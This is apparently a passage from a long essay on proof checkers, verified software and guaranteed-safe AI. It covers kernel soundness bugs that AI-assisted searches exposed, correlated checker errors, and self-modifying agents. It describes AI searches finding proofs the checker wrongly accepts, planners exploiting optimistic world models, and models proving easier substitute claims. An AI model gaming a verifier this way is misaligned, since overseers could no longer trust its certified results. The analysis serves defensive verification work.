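Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, built a related system in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. The proof assistant runs "outer" HOL, and "inner" HOL is a description of the same logic inside it. Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar added software that constructs a model in which a given inner sentence means the same as its outer counterpart. Together, these results give "if φ is provable,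 then φ". The construction must assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, because HOL cannot prove its own consistency.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. A single use of reflection would be enough if every new version had to keep the replacement mechanism unchanged. If new versions may change it, the designers need to use reflection repeatedly, which the basic principle doesn't allow because the inner proof cannot assume the cardinal that the outer proof assumed.

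One solution is to count cardinals. Let L(t) be, roughly, the statement that there are t distinct strongly inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) be the statement that system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The current system may install v only with a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).

1. If there is such a proof, the reflection theorem gives: for every t, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).
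2. The original system is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely itself and every v that it may install is safe for t updates.
3. So L(t + 1) implies that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. The designers check the case of no updates directly.

The result has the same form as the proof that the system requires from v, so v can keep the mechanism and justify it by the same argument. Each update uses up one cardinal, much as each handover uses up one unit of κ. To cover any number of updates, the designers must assume L(t) for every t, which follows from the existence of a still larger cardinal, a Mahlo cardinal. If there were only ten of the cardinals that L counts, the argument would still guarantee ten updates.

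The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. *New paper* (2015), the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory, mostly with HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition serve many types. The next goal was to build toy agents that reason in this way. Kumar (2017) said the purpose of such an implementation was to find out whether all the details work out and how hard that is. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth returning to self-modifying systems, provided that each modification carries a proof.

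| Construction | Consistent? | Sound? | What a parent can trust its successor about | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory trusts the next, with no condition | No | No | Everything, but worthlessly | Every theory proves every statement |
| Herreshoff's and Visser's sequences | Yes, if ZF is | No | Everything, sometimes wrongly | Each theory proves that ZF is inconsistent. Successors get weaker, but never weaker than PA |
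| Fallenstein's sequence | Yes, if ZFC is | Yes | Π1 claims | Successors get weaker, but never weaker than PA |
| Łełyk and Walsh's sequence over PA | Yes | Yes | Σ1 and Π2 claims | Successors get weaker, but never weaker than PA |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Any claim, with κ − 1 in place of κ, if κ is greater than 0 | No strength from one version to the next, but no version proves more arithmetic than PA or that it is safe forever |
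| Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation | Yes, if the cardinals exist | Yes, if the cardinals exist | Safety for t further updates | One large cardinal for each update |

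## Does the checking program enforce its own logic?

An agent that acts on proofs in a theory T relies on a program to check them. The program should accept only T-proofs, but even if T is sound, a bug could make it accept a proof of False. Since everything follows from False, the program would then also accept a proof that the warehouse robot never enters the aisle and a proof that it drives straight there. The verifier would be inconsistent even though T is not, so even the "never" claims that need only consistency would be unreliable. Such a bug is worse than a false axiom such as "PA is inconsistent", which leaves those claims reliable.

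A bug in the kernel affects only the proofs that use it, so how much it matters depends on where a proof comes from. A mathematician who formalises a theorem in good faith will rarely stumble on such a bug, but a program that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find one, because a proof of False that uses the bug is often shorter than a real proof of something hard.

### Kernels and what they protect against

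Most proof assistants owe their reliability to a design from Edinburgh LCF, a late-1970s system that grew out of earlier work by Robin Milner. Lawrence Paulson, co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, describes the design in *50 years of proof assistants*. Theorems have their own data type, thm, and only a few functions, known as the kernel, can produce data of that type. Each of them applies an axiom or a rule of inference. Users can write search procedures, called tactics, of any complexity, but a tactic can get a theorem only through the kernel. A mistake in a tactic may stop it from finding a proof, but it can't create a false theorem. HOL Light, which follows this design, has a kernel of about 500 lines.

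In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 3 is an expression of the type "number". Tactics build the expression, and the kernel then checks that it has the right type. A contributor to the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* says that tactics have never been part of the trusted base and may contain bugs "as long as they do not corrupt memory". The contributor also warns that the kernel accepts any well-formed axiom a user adds, so someone still has to check which axioms a proof uses.

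Because the finished proof is an expression, people can save it and give it to a second checker. Lean users have several layers of checking available:

- The official kernel, in C++, protects against faulty tactics.
- Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. It uses a sandbox and an exported copy of the proof. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean is processing the file, and these could otherwise tamper with the kernel's memory.
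- nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, protects against bugs in the official kernel. Comparator can run it as an additional check.
- Lean4Lean, by Mario Carneiro, is a checker in Lean itself, for which he hopes to prove correctness.

None of these helps if Lean's theory is inconsistent, since every correct checker would then accept the same proof of False.

### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in proof assistants. The experiment produced seven in Rocq and some in Lean's unofficial kernels, but none in Lean's official kernel.

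Lean's good result did not last. On 22 July its developers fixed a bug that let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible, and Comparator was not affected.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who had earlier implemented reflection in HOL4 with Fallenstein, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the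 bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, gives this history in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The flaw was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can be defined as a label with a list of smaller trees. Because this definition uses trees inside the type of lists, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to process it. Some types take a parameter that they never use, and when the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped the value given for such a parameter without checking it. A user could therefore put a meaningless expression there and build a proof of False around it. Lean's normal input language catches the bad expression, so the exploit requires a metaprogram that sends the definition directly to the kernel.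 De Moura stresses that the error was in the program and does not affect Lean's theory. According to Lean's notes of 28 July 2026, the exploit worked even through Comparator.

More followed. Lean's notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Lean's notes of 21 August 2026 describe three more routes to False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models:

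- The kernel remembers which expressions it has found equal, and it put them into groups, so that if a equals b and b equals c, it also treated a and c as equal. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two things are equal, and the grouping made its answers depend on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent turned this inconsistency into two different proofs of False.
- Lean's theory counts any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a feature that Broekhoff (2025), in *Don't trust, verify*, lists as definitional proof irrelevance. The kernel must therefore never let anyone extract data from a proof. If one proof contained the number 0 and another the number 1, their equality would give 0 = 1. In some cases where the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a statement, it assumed that it wasn't, and allowed the extraction.
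- Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could force this counter to overflow, corrupt the memory and get False accepted.

All three exploits need a deliberately constructed input. According to Lean's notes of 14 September 2026, they matter for people who check proofs from an untrusted source, but not for people who only process their own code. That is reassuring for most mathematicians, but less so for an agent that accepts proofs from a cleverer successor.

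Most of these flaws were probably already in the kernel in March, when Stérin's search found nothing there. Whether a search for proofs of False succeeds depends on the searcher's ability as well as on the kernel, and better models arrived within months.

### Do two checkers multiply the protection?

De Moura addresses such bugs by having different people write several kernels. The main reason, according to Lean's June 2026 presentation, is that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both should accept only one in a million.

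The calculation is right only if the errors are independent. The probability that checkers A and B both accept a bad proof is

P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts).

The second factor is one in a thousand only if B is no more likely to accept an invalid proof when A has accepted it. The bugs of 2026 show how this assumption can fail.

| Flaw in the official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
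|---|---|---|
| Unchecked value in a nested type (fixed 28 July) | Does not have it, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz proof through another bug | Has the same flaw |
| Order-dependent equality (fixed 21 August) | Rejects both exploits | No reported result |
| Data extracted from a proof (fixed 21 August) | Accepts the same false proof | Believed not to have it |
| Overflowing reference count (fixed 21 August) | Not affected | Runs on the same Lean runtime |

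Lean4Lean had the July bug because Carneiro adapted its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's page on Lean4Lean calls it "not really an independent implementation". nanoda is a separate implementation in another language, yet it also had the bug that let data out of proofs. A programmer who writes a second kernel must implement the same difficult rules and may misunderstand them in the same place.

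The Collatz proof combined two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Putting a separate exploit for each checker into the same file doesn't work, because each checker would reject the other's exploit. The same expression has to get past both. The official kernel accepted any expression at all in one place. nanoda checked that place, but its old version failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression, called a projection. The proof put a bad projection there, and both checkers accepted it. Two bugs can combine like this whenever one checker leaves a place unchecked and the other checks it too leniently.

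When a search looks for bad files that both checkers accept, their average error rates hardly matter. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts only one in a billion of all possible bad files. If both accept even one of the same bad files, a search that can find that file succeeds every time it runs. Adding a checker reduces the number of bad files that pass every check, which may make the search much harder, but nobody can calculate how much harder from the separate error rates.

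The false proof in the Collatz case needed a different bug in each of two programs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before anyone reported the bug in the official checker, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. De Moura reasonably concludes that independent checking still works, provided users keep both programs up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

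The reply doesn't cover the August bug that let data out of proofs. The official kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof, and no earlier fix to nanoda had dealt with the bug. Lean4Lean, a third checker, might have caught it, since Lean's developers believe it did not have the bug. But it would not have helped against the nested-type bug a month earlier. It seems best to treat each extra checker as a further obstacle, more useful the more its workings differ from the others', and not to assign a number to the combination.

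The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests checkers for Lean, gives broader evidence on shared errors. In November 2026 it tested 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean, accepted none of the proofs, though some declined to judge certain ones. The other nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total, and six of them accepted the same one.

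If each checker's mistakes had fallen on the tests at random, the chance of six checkers failing the same test would be below 1 in 10,000. The six include two pairs that appear to be versions of the same program, but counting each pair once still gives a chance below 1 in 100. Some tests are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Perfect scores also call for some caution, because several of the tests match bugs that people had already found and fixed, and a checker that handles these known tricks may still miss new ones.

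### Putting less into the kernel

Paulson drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, he grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that someone may find a monstrous one tomorrow, but he objects that kernels like Lean's do work that other code could do.

Isabelle's higher-order logic and HOL Light have no kernel rules for inductive types or recursive functions. When a user defines a type of trees, ordinary code outside the kernel builds it from existing types and proves that it behaves as a type of trees should. The kernel checks every step of that proof, so if the construction contains a mistake like the one of 28 July, the proof fails and the user sees an error message.

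This argument fits the evidence well. Of the eight bugs that Lean's developers fixed between 22 July and 21 August, two concerned nested types, one concerned universe levels (which rank types by size), one concerned the equality cache and one concerned the extraction of data. HOL Light's kernel has none of these features. A smaller kernel is also easier for others to reimplement, so Paulson's proposal and de Moura's are compatible.

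Keeping the kernel small has drawbacks. The Lean and Rocq kernels can run programs, so a proof can include a long calculation by having the kernel run it. HOL Light has to derive each step from its basic rules. This is practical partly because HOL Light normally doesn't keep its proofs. A system that saves proofs for other checkers has to keep them short. Many Lean and Rocq users also want a proof to contain a program they can run.

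A small kernel still depends on the language it is written in. The LCF design assumes that only the kernel can create or alter a theorem. But HOL Light is written in OCaml, whose strings used to be mutable, so code outside the kernel could change a name inside a finished theorem.

Paulson used to think that kernel bugs mattered little in practice. In an Isabelle mailing list thread started by Schmalz, he wrote that he had never known a soundness bug to ruin a project, but had often seen projects ruined by an unrealistic model, a wrong axiom or a proof of a property that didn't matter. That was a fair summary when people wrote the proofs, but the Collatz "disproof" depended entirely on a soundness bug.

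### Checkers with a proof of correctness

A kernel is a short program with an exact specification, so it is a natural thing to verify. Two claims need separating:

1. The program enforces its logic: whenever it accepts a statement, the statement has a proof in T.
2. T is sound, so what the program accepts is true.

The bugs of 2026 are failures of claim 1. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving this claim about its own checker. If one can read the T-proof off the program's run, the claim is that every run passes a mechanical test, which makes it Π1. A proof of it in a consistent theory is therefore reliable. Claim 2 implies that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove it, and researchers who want to prove it have to assume something stronger.

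| Checker | What the proof covers | System that checked the proof | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | A detailed model of the core rules, without definitions | HOL Light | A very large set, or else HOL without its axiom of infinity |
| Milawa | Both claims, down to machine code | HOL4 | None, because HOL4 is stronger than Milawa's logic |
| Candle | Both claims, down to machine code | HOL4 | A universe of sets, for claim 2 only |
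| MetaRocq | Claim 1, for a checker that handles a large part of Rocq's theory | Rocq | Every well-typed expression finishes computing |
| Lean4Lean | Claim 1, unfinished | Lean | Claim 2 would need axioms stronger than Lean's theory |

John Harrison verified a model of HOL Light's core inside HOL Light in 2006, and got around Gödel's theorem in two ways. He first removed the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite set, and used the full logic to prove that the remaining rules are sound. He then restored that axiom and proved the full logic sound using a new axiom that provides a much larger set. The two proofs are nearly the same, and either would have exposed a mistake in one of the ordinary rules, such as a mishandled variable. However, Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions, and he reasoned about a description of the OCaml code, not about OCaml itself.

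Jared Davis's Milawa replaces its own checker, much as a parent agent hands over to a child. It starts with a checker that accepts only very small steps. A user can then propose a faster checker that accepts larger steps, together with a proof that every statement the new one accepts already has a proof in small steps. Milawa switches once the current checker accepts this proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof has to show only that the statements are provable, not that they are true. The new checker adds no theorems and only makes proofs shorter. An agent that lets its child act in the world also needs the child's conclusions to be true. Davis and Magnus Myreen established that guarantee outside Milawa, by proving in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, running on a verified Lisp system called Jitawa, accepts only true statements.

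Candle is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so its correctness proof covers the machine code and any programs a user runs inside the prover. This rules out tampering with finished theorems, which the changeable strings once allowed. Proving that Candle outputs only theorems of higher-order logic needs no new axiom, but proving that those theorems are true requires assuming that there is a universe of sets that contains an infinite set and is closed under operations such as taking all subsets. HOL4 cannot prove that such a universe exists.

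MetaRocq describes Rocq's theory inside Rocq and proves that a type checker follows it. The checker compares expressions by computing with them, so it gives an answer only if the computation finishes. MetaRocq assumes that the computation always finishes for well-typed expressions, a property called strong normalisation. This assumption implies that the theory is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it if Rocq is consistent.

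Lean4Lean is the least complete of these projects. Carneiro's 2024 paper reports first steps towards proving that the checker follows Lean's theory. The July bug shows why finishing that proof matters, since an attempt to complete it would have failed at the treatment of nested types. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's theory is about as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Proving the theory sound therefore requires assumptions stronger than all of these.

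### What a soundness proof is worth

A stronger theory S can prove that T is sound when T is not, even if S is consistent. For example, let T be PA plus the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and let S be second-order arithmetic plus the same axiom. Second-order arithmetic can define truth for arithmetical statements and prove that PA's axioms are true. S also includes the extra axiom, so it proves that all of T's theorems are true.

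Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then S is consistent too, because ZFC proves everything that second-order arithmetic proves but, by Gödel's theorem, doesn't prove its own consistency. S certifies T, and T proves that the warehouse robot will stop even if its shutdown routine first searches for a contradiction in ZFC. But that search never finds one, so a robot with this routine never stops.

A proof in S that T is *consistent* doesn't have this weakness, since "T is consistent" is a Π1 claim, and any Π1 claim S proves is true if S is consistent. But S usually contains T, in which case S can't be consistent unless T is. Anyone who doubts T should then doubt S at least as much, so the proof gives them no new reason for confidence. To be sure that T's claims about programs eventually stopping are true, they again have to assume that S has the property they wanted for T, which is Σ1-soundness.

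These proofs are still valuable, mostly for claim 1, because they let people trust a readable specification instead of thousands of lines of code. Soundness proofs also help when T's rules are complicated and S's axioms are familiar, because they show that the rules introduce no errors that the axioms don't already allow.

A checker also has to check the proof of correctness, and a kernel with a bug might accept a false proof that it has none. Harrison's answer for HOL Light is in effect that an honest author would have to exploit the bug by accident, at exactly the point where the proof should have failed. That is unlikely if a person wrote the proof with care. The answer is weaker if a model wrote the proof by searching for anything the kernel would accept, and then it makes sense to check the proof with a system whose kernel works differently. Candle's proof, which HOL4 checked, extends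 to the machine code but assumes that the processor executes that code correctly.

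## Are the assumptions behind verified software true of the machine?

Even if the warehouse robot's owners have a sound theory and a checker with no bugs, a proof about the robot still starts from axioms about its sensors, processor and surroundings, as the Gödel machine's proofs start from axioms about its hardware. The owners can't use mathematics to find out whether those axioms are true.

### A correct proof from a false sensor axiom

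Suppose the robot must never exceed 2 metres per second. Ten times a second its controller reads a speed sensor. It accelerates if the reading is at most 1.7, and otherwise it brakes. The engineers adopt two axioms:

- The reading is always within 0.1 m/s of the true speed.
- Between two readings, the speed rises by at most 0.2 m/s if the robot is accelerating, and does not rise if it is braking.

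The robot starts at rest. The controller accelerates only when the reading is at most 1.7, so the true speed is then at most 1.8 and stays at or below 2.0 until the next reading. When the controller brakes, the speed does not rise. By induction, the robot never exceeds the limit.

Then a mechanic fits wheels that are 20% larger. The sensor counts wheel turns and still calculates speed using the old wheel size, so it shows the true speed divided by 1.2. If the robot gains 0.2 m/s between readings, it eventually reaches 2.0 m/s. The sensor shows 1.67 m/s, so the controller accelerates again and the robot reaches 2.2 m/s.

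The axioms are still consistent, because a robot with the old wheels satisfies both of them. Looking for a contradiction therefore won't reveal the mistake, and the robot's log shows a top speed of only 1.83. The claim that the controller brakes whenever the sensor reading is above 1.7 is still true after the change of wheels, because it is only about the program.

### Two bugs outside the proofs of lean-zip

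Real verified programs fail in similar ways. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't show that the program makes data smaller, since a program that just copied its input would satisfy it too. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced.

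kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports tests from April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that anyone had verified the code and give up early. The agent, Claude, ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere.

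Both involve a 156-byte archive that declares an absurdly large size for a file inside it. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads archives. It passes the declared size on without checking it, so the program tries to reserve more memory than the machine has and crashes.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads the file into a 23-byte buffer and can overwrite the memory beyond it. Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, so proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed this bug.

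An assumption about compiled code can also enter a proof openly, as an axiom. Lean's native_decide command runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Together, the two answers imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's last theorem follows from this contradiction in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" includes the assumption about compiled code.

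### The dispute over verified cryptography

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library with many verified parts. The tool hax translates libcrux's Rust code into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen, nine of them in code that nobody had verified. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging protocol.

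Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust F*, the translation tools, the compiler and the system libraries. He compared libcrux with HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F*. In nine years, HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of supporting C code. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

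Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* answered with three errors, all in the part that implements ML-KEM, a standard for encryption that should resist quantum computers:

- ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, one multiplies by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number, which in integer arithmetic means adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification added 1664 instead, which is right for shortening but wrong for expanding. With d = 1, it turns 0 into 832.
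- The specification of encryption added two polynomials written in different representations, because it left out the step that converts one of them.
- A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, all fit in a single bit.

All three errors are real, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the first when it says that the specification and the standard disagree on every input. For d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.

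Bhargavan's statement is still defensible if read narrowly. In the first two cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong, and in all three the build system accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them. But Cryspen's status page listed modules involved as fully verified, and a customer would have believed it. Running the proofs should have exposed all three errors, since correct code does not meet a wrong specification and F* cannot prove a false lemma. It is worse when the code shares its specification's mistake, because then the proof succeeds. That seems to have happened in HACL*, where correcting the two specifications required changing the code too.

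In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* examined hax itself. It says that hax gives real guarantees for simple code with bounded loops, but it also presents small programs, written to demonstrate the problem, that F* accepts even though the security property is missing or unproved. Three of them fail for different reasons.

| What the F* model assumes | What the machine does | Status of the assumption |
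|---|---|---|
| An addition that overflows stops the program | In release builds the result silently wraps round | Consistent but false |
| A certain bit of the secret key is 0, because the developer told the prover to assume it | The line before sets that bit to 1 | Contradicts the code, so everything follows |
| Rotating the bits of a 32-bit number gives some 32-bit number | It rotates them by the stated amount | True, but too weak to tell a right amount from a wrong one |

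A search for contradictions would find only the second. Symbolic Software recommends running this search and adding an option that makes the model treat overflow as release builds do.

### Proving the compiled program

Proving things about the compiled program instead of its source removes the assumption that the compiler is correct. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs in Isabelle/HOL, extended their proofs to the binary and say that this "massively reduces the assumptions". The remaining assumptions are mostly about hardware. The processor has to follow its manual, and no device may write into the kernel's memory unnoticed. The developers have also long listed the assumption that some low-level code, such as the code that manages caches, is correct.

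Verifying seL4 took about twenty person-years, but with AI such verification now takes far less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. The project automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the test programs don't fail on any input up to 64 megabytes, and in the process found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

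The claims are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they are that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A library can meet that specification and still compute wrong answers. The proofs start from 239 test entry points, so they don't cover functions that those tests never call. They apply to RISC-V binaries in a modelled Linux environment, whereas most phones and laptops run binaries for other processors. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems caused by multithreading, dynamic linking or malfunctioning hardware.

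The difference between a consistent theory and a sound one hardly matters here. If the modelled machine is deterministic and has a fixed amount of memory, it has finitely many states, and a program that has not exited after as many steps as there are states never will. The claim that a program exits normally on every input up to 64 megabytes is then bounded, and consistency is enough to trust a proof of it. Whether the claim also holds for the real machine depends on whether the model matches it.

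Other groups have applied the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports an end-to-end proof about a Linux program on x86, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of Signal's own library as compiled for ARM processors. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof, but someone still has to check the 26,000 lines against Signal's goals and ARM's manual.

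As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk moves into the specification and modelling assumptions. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by having people guide the writing of the specification and by accepting only proofs of the approved version. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck.

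### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose certifying AI systems in a similar way. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

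They grade world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
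| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

The claim "Whatever the sensor shows, the controller brakes above 1.7" is at level 5. Specifications are rated on a separate scale, which runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, everything humans might want in every context. A hand-written speed limit is at level 3 on that scale.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, because a neural network can suggest plans by any method and the verifier only has to check the plans. The world model doesn't have to be exact either. If it allows at least everything the real world can do, then a proof that nothing bad happens in the model also holds for the world. For example, the engineers could have assumed only that the sensor shows at least the true speed divided by 1.2. The controller could then accelerate only at readings up to 1.5 m/s, which means a true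 speed of at most 1.8 m/s, and the proof would work for both sets of wheels. With the old wheels, the robot would never go faster than 1.8 m/s, which is a modest restriction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, by allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues could only hope that AI would make the proofs practical, and for software it now has. It is still unclear whether anyone can supply the world models. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries rest on models of processors, which manufacturers build to match a manual. No such manual exists for the behavior of the people in the aisle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

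They also address the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must itself be able to predict the world, so good enough world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a safety model has to be right about every plan the verifier might accept, while the AI has to be right only about its own plan and can adjust as it watches what happens. People also have to be able to audit the safety model.

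A planner that looks for the fastest plan the verifier will accept tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic, such as a patch of floor with less grip than the model assumes. As with bugs in a kernel, a low average error gives little assurance when a search is likely to find the exceptions. Generous margins like the one for the sensor are the best protection, but someone has to know how wide to make them.

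Their other, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where other people can dispute and test them. Writing them down also gives designers a reason to prefer arrangements that need only a small model. Showing that a steel barrier will keep the robot out of the aisle requires assumptions about steel and about the robot's weight and top speed, but none about its software.

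### Does self-modification rule out certification?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no general AI can keep a safety certificate while it rewrites itself. The argument builds on Rice's theorem: for any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have it or none do, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The paper applies this to the property "safety status survives the next self-modification". It shows that no algorithm decides that property for every program, given three conditions:

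1. What the new version computes depends only on what the old version computed, not on how its code was written.
2. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
3. At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The second condition seems to exclude claims like "never enters the aisle", since a program that does nothing satisfies them. This gap isn't serious, because the same proof works if such a program counts as safe and has a safe successor.

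The trouble is in the corollary, which makes two claims that do not follow. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. The second is that lasting certification is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. For a counterexample to both, suppose a program assigns a speed to each of the requests 0, 1, 2 and so on. Call it safe if it answers every request and gives request 0 a speed of at most 100. Each self-modification shifts the list by one, so the new program gives request n the speed that the old one gave request n + 1. All three conditions hold. An algorithm can tell whether a safe program's successor is safe by running the program on request 1, which it is certain to answer, and checking that the speed is at most 100. And a program that alternates between speeds 10 and 20 behaves differently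 after every modification but stays safe forever.

Rice's theorem is about a judge who must give the right answer for every program. A designer can choose a program that is easy to judge, and a verifier can refuse whatever it cannot prove. Suppose the robot's controller installs a new version only if it comes with a proof that the new version never commands a speed above the limit and keeps the same rule for later versions. The first condition now fails, because two programs with the same behaviour may come with different proofs. The third fails too, as long as the theorems of this kind are true, for which a consistent theory is enough. The Milawa prover already replaces its own checker in a similar way. (If the new version will also act on proofs that it finds itself, the Löbian obstacle returns.)

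Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, and counts the lost self-improvement as a drawback. That is fair, since the controller will reject some good versions because it cannot prove they are safe. The paper's impossibility results therefore limit what a universal verifier can do, but they don't rule out systems designed for verification.

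### What testing can establish

In all these arguments the proof takes you from assumptions to a conclusion, and only observation can tell you whether the assumptions hold.

| Argument | What must be true of the world | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot obeys the speed limit | The sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s | Measure the speed with a second instrument |
| lean-zip restores the original data | Lean's compiler and runtime follow the logic | Fuzz the compiled program |
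| ML-KEM code meets its specification | The specification matches the published standard | Run the specification on examples from the standard |
| Library test programs don't crash | RISC-V chips and Linux behave as modelled | Run the same instructions on the model and on a chip |
| An AI's plan is safe according to a world model | The model allows everything that can really happen | Look for events that the model excludes |

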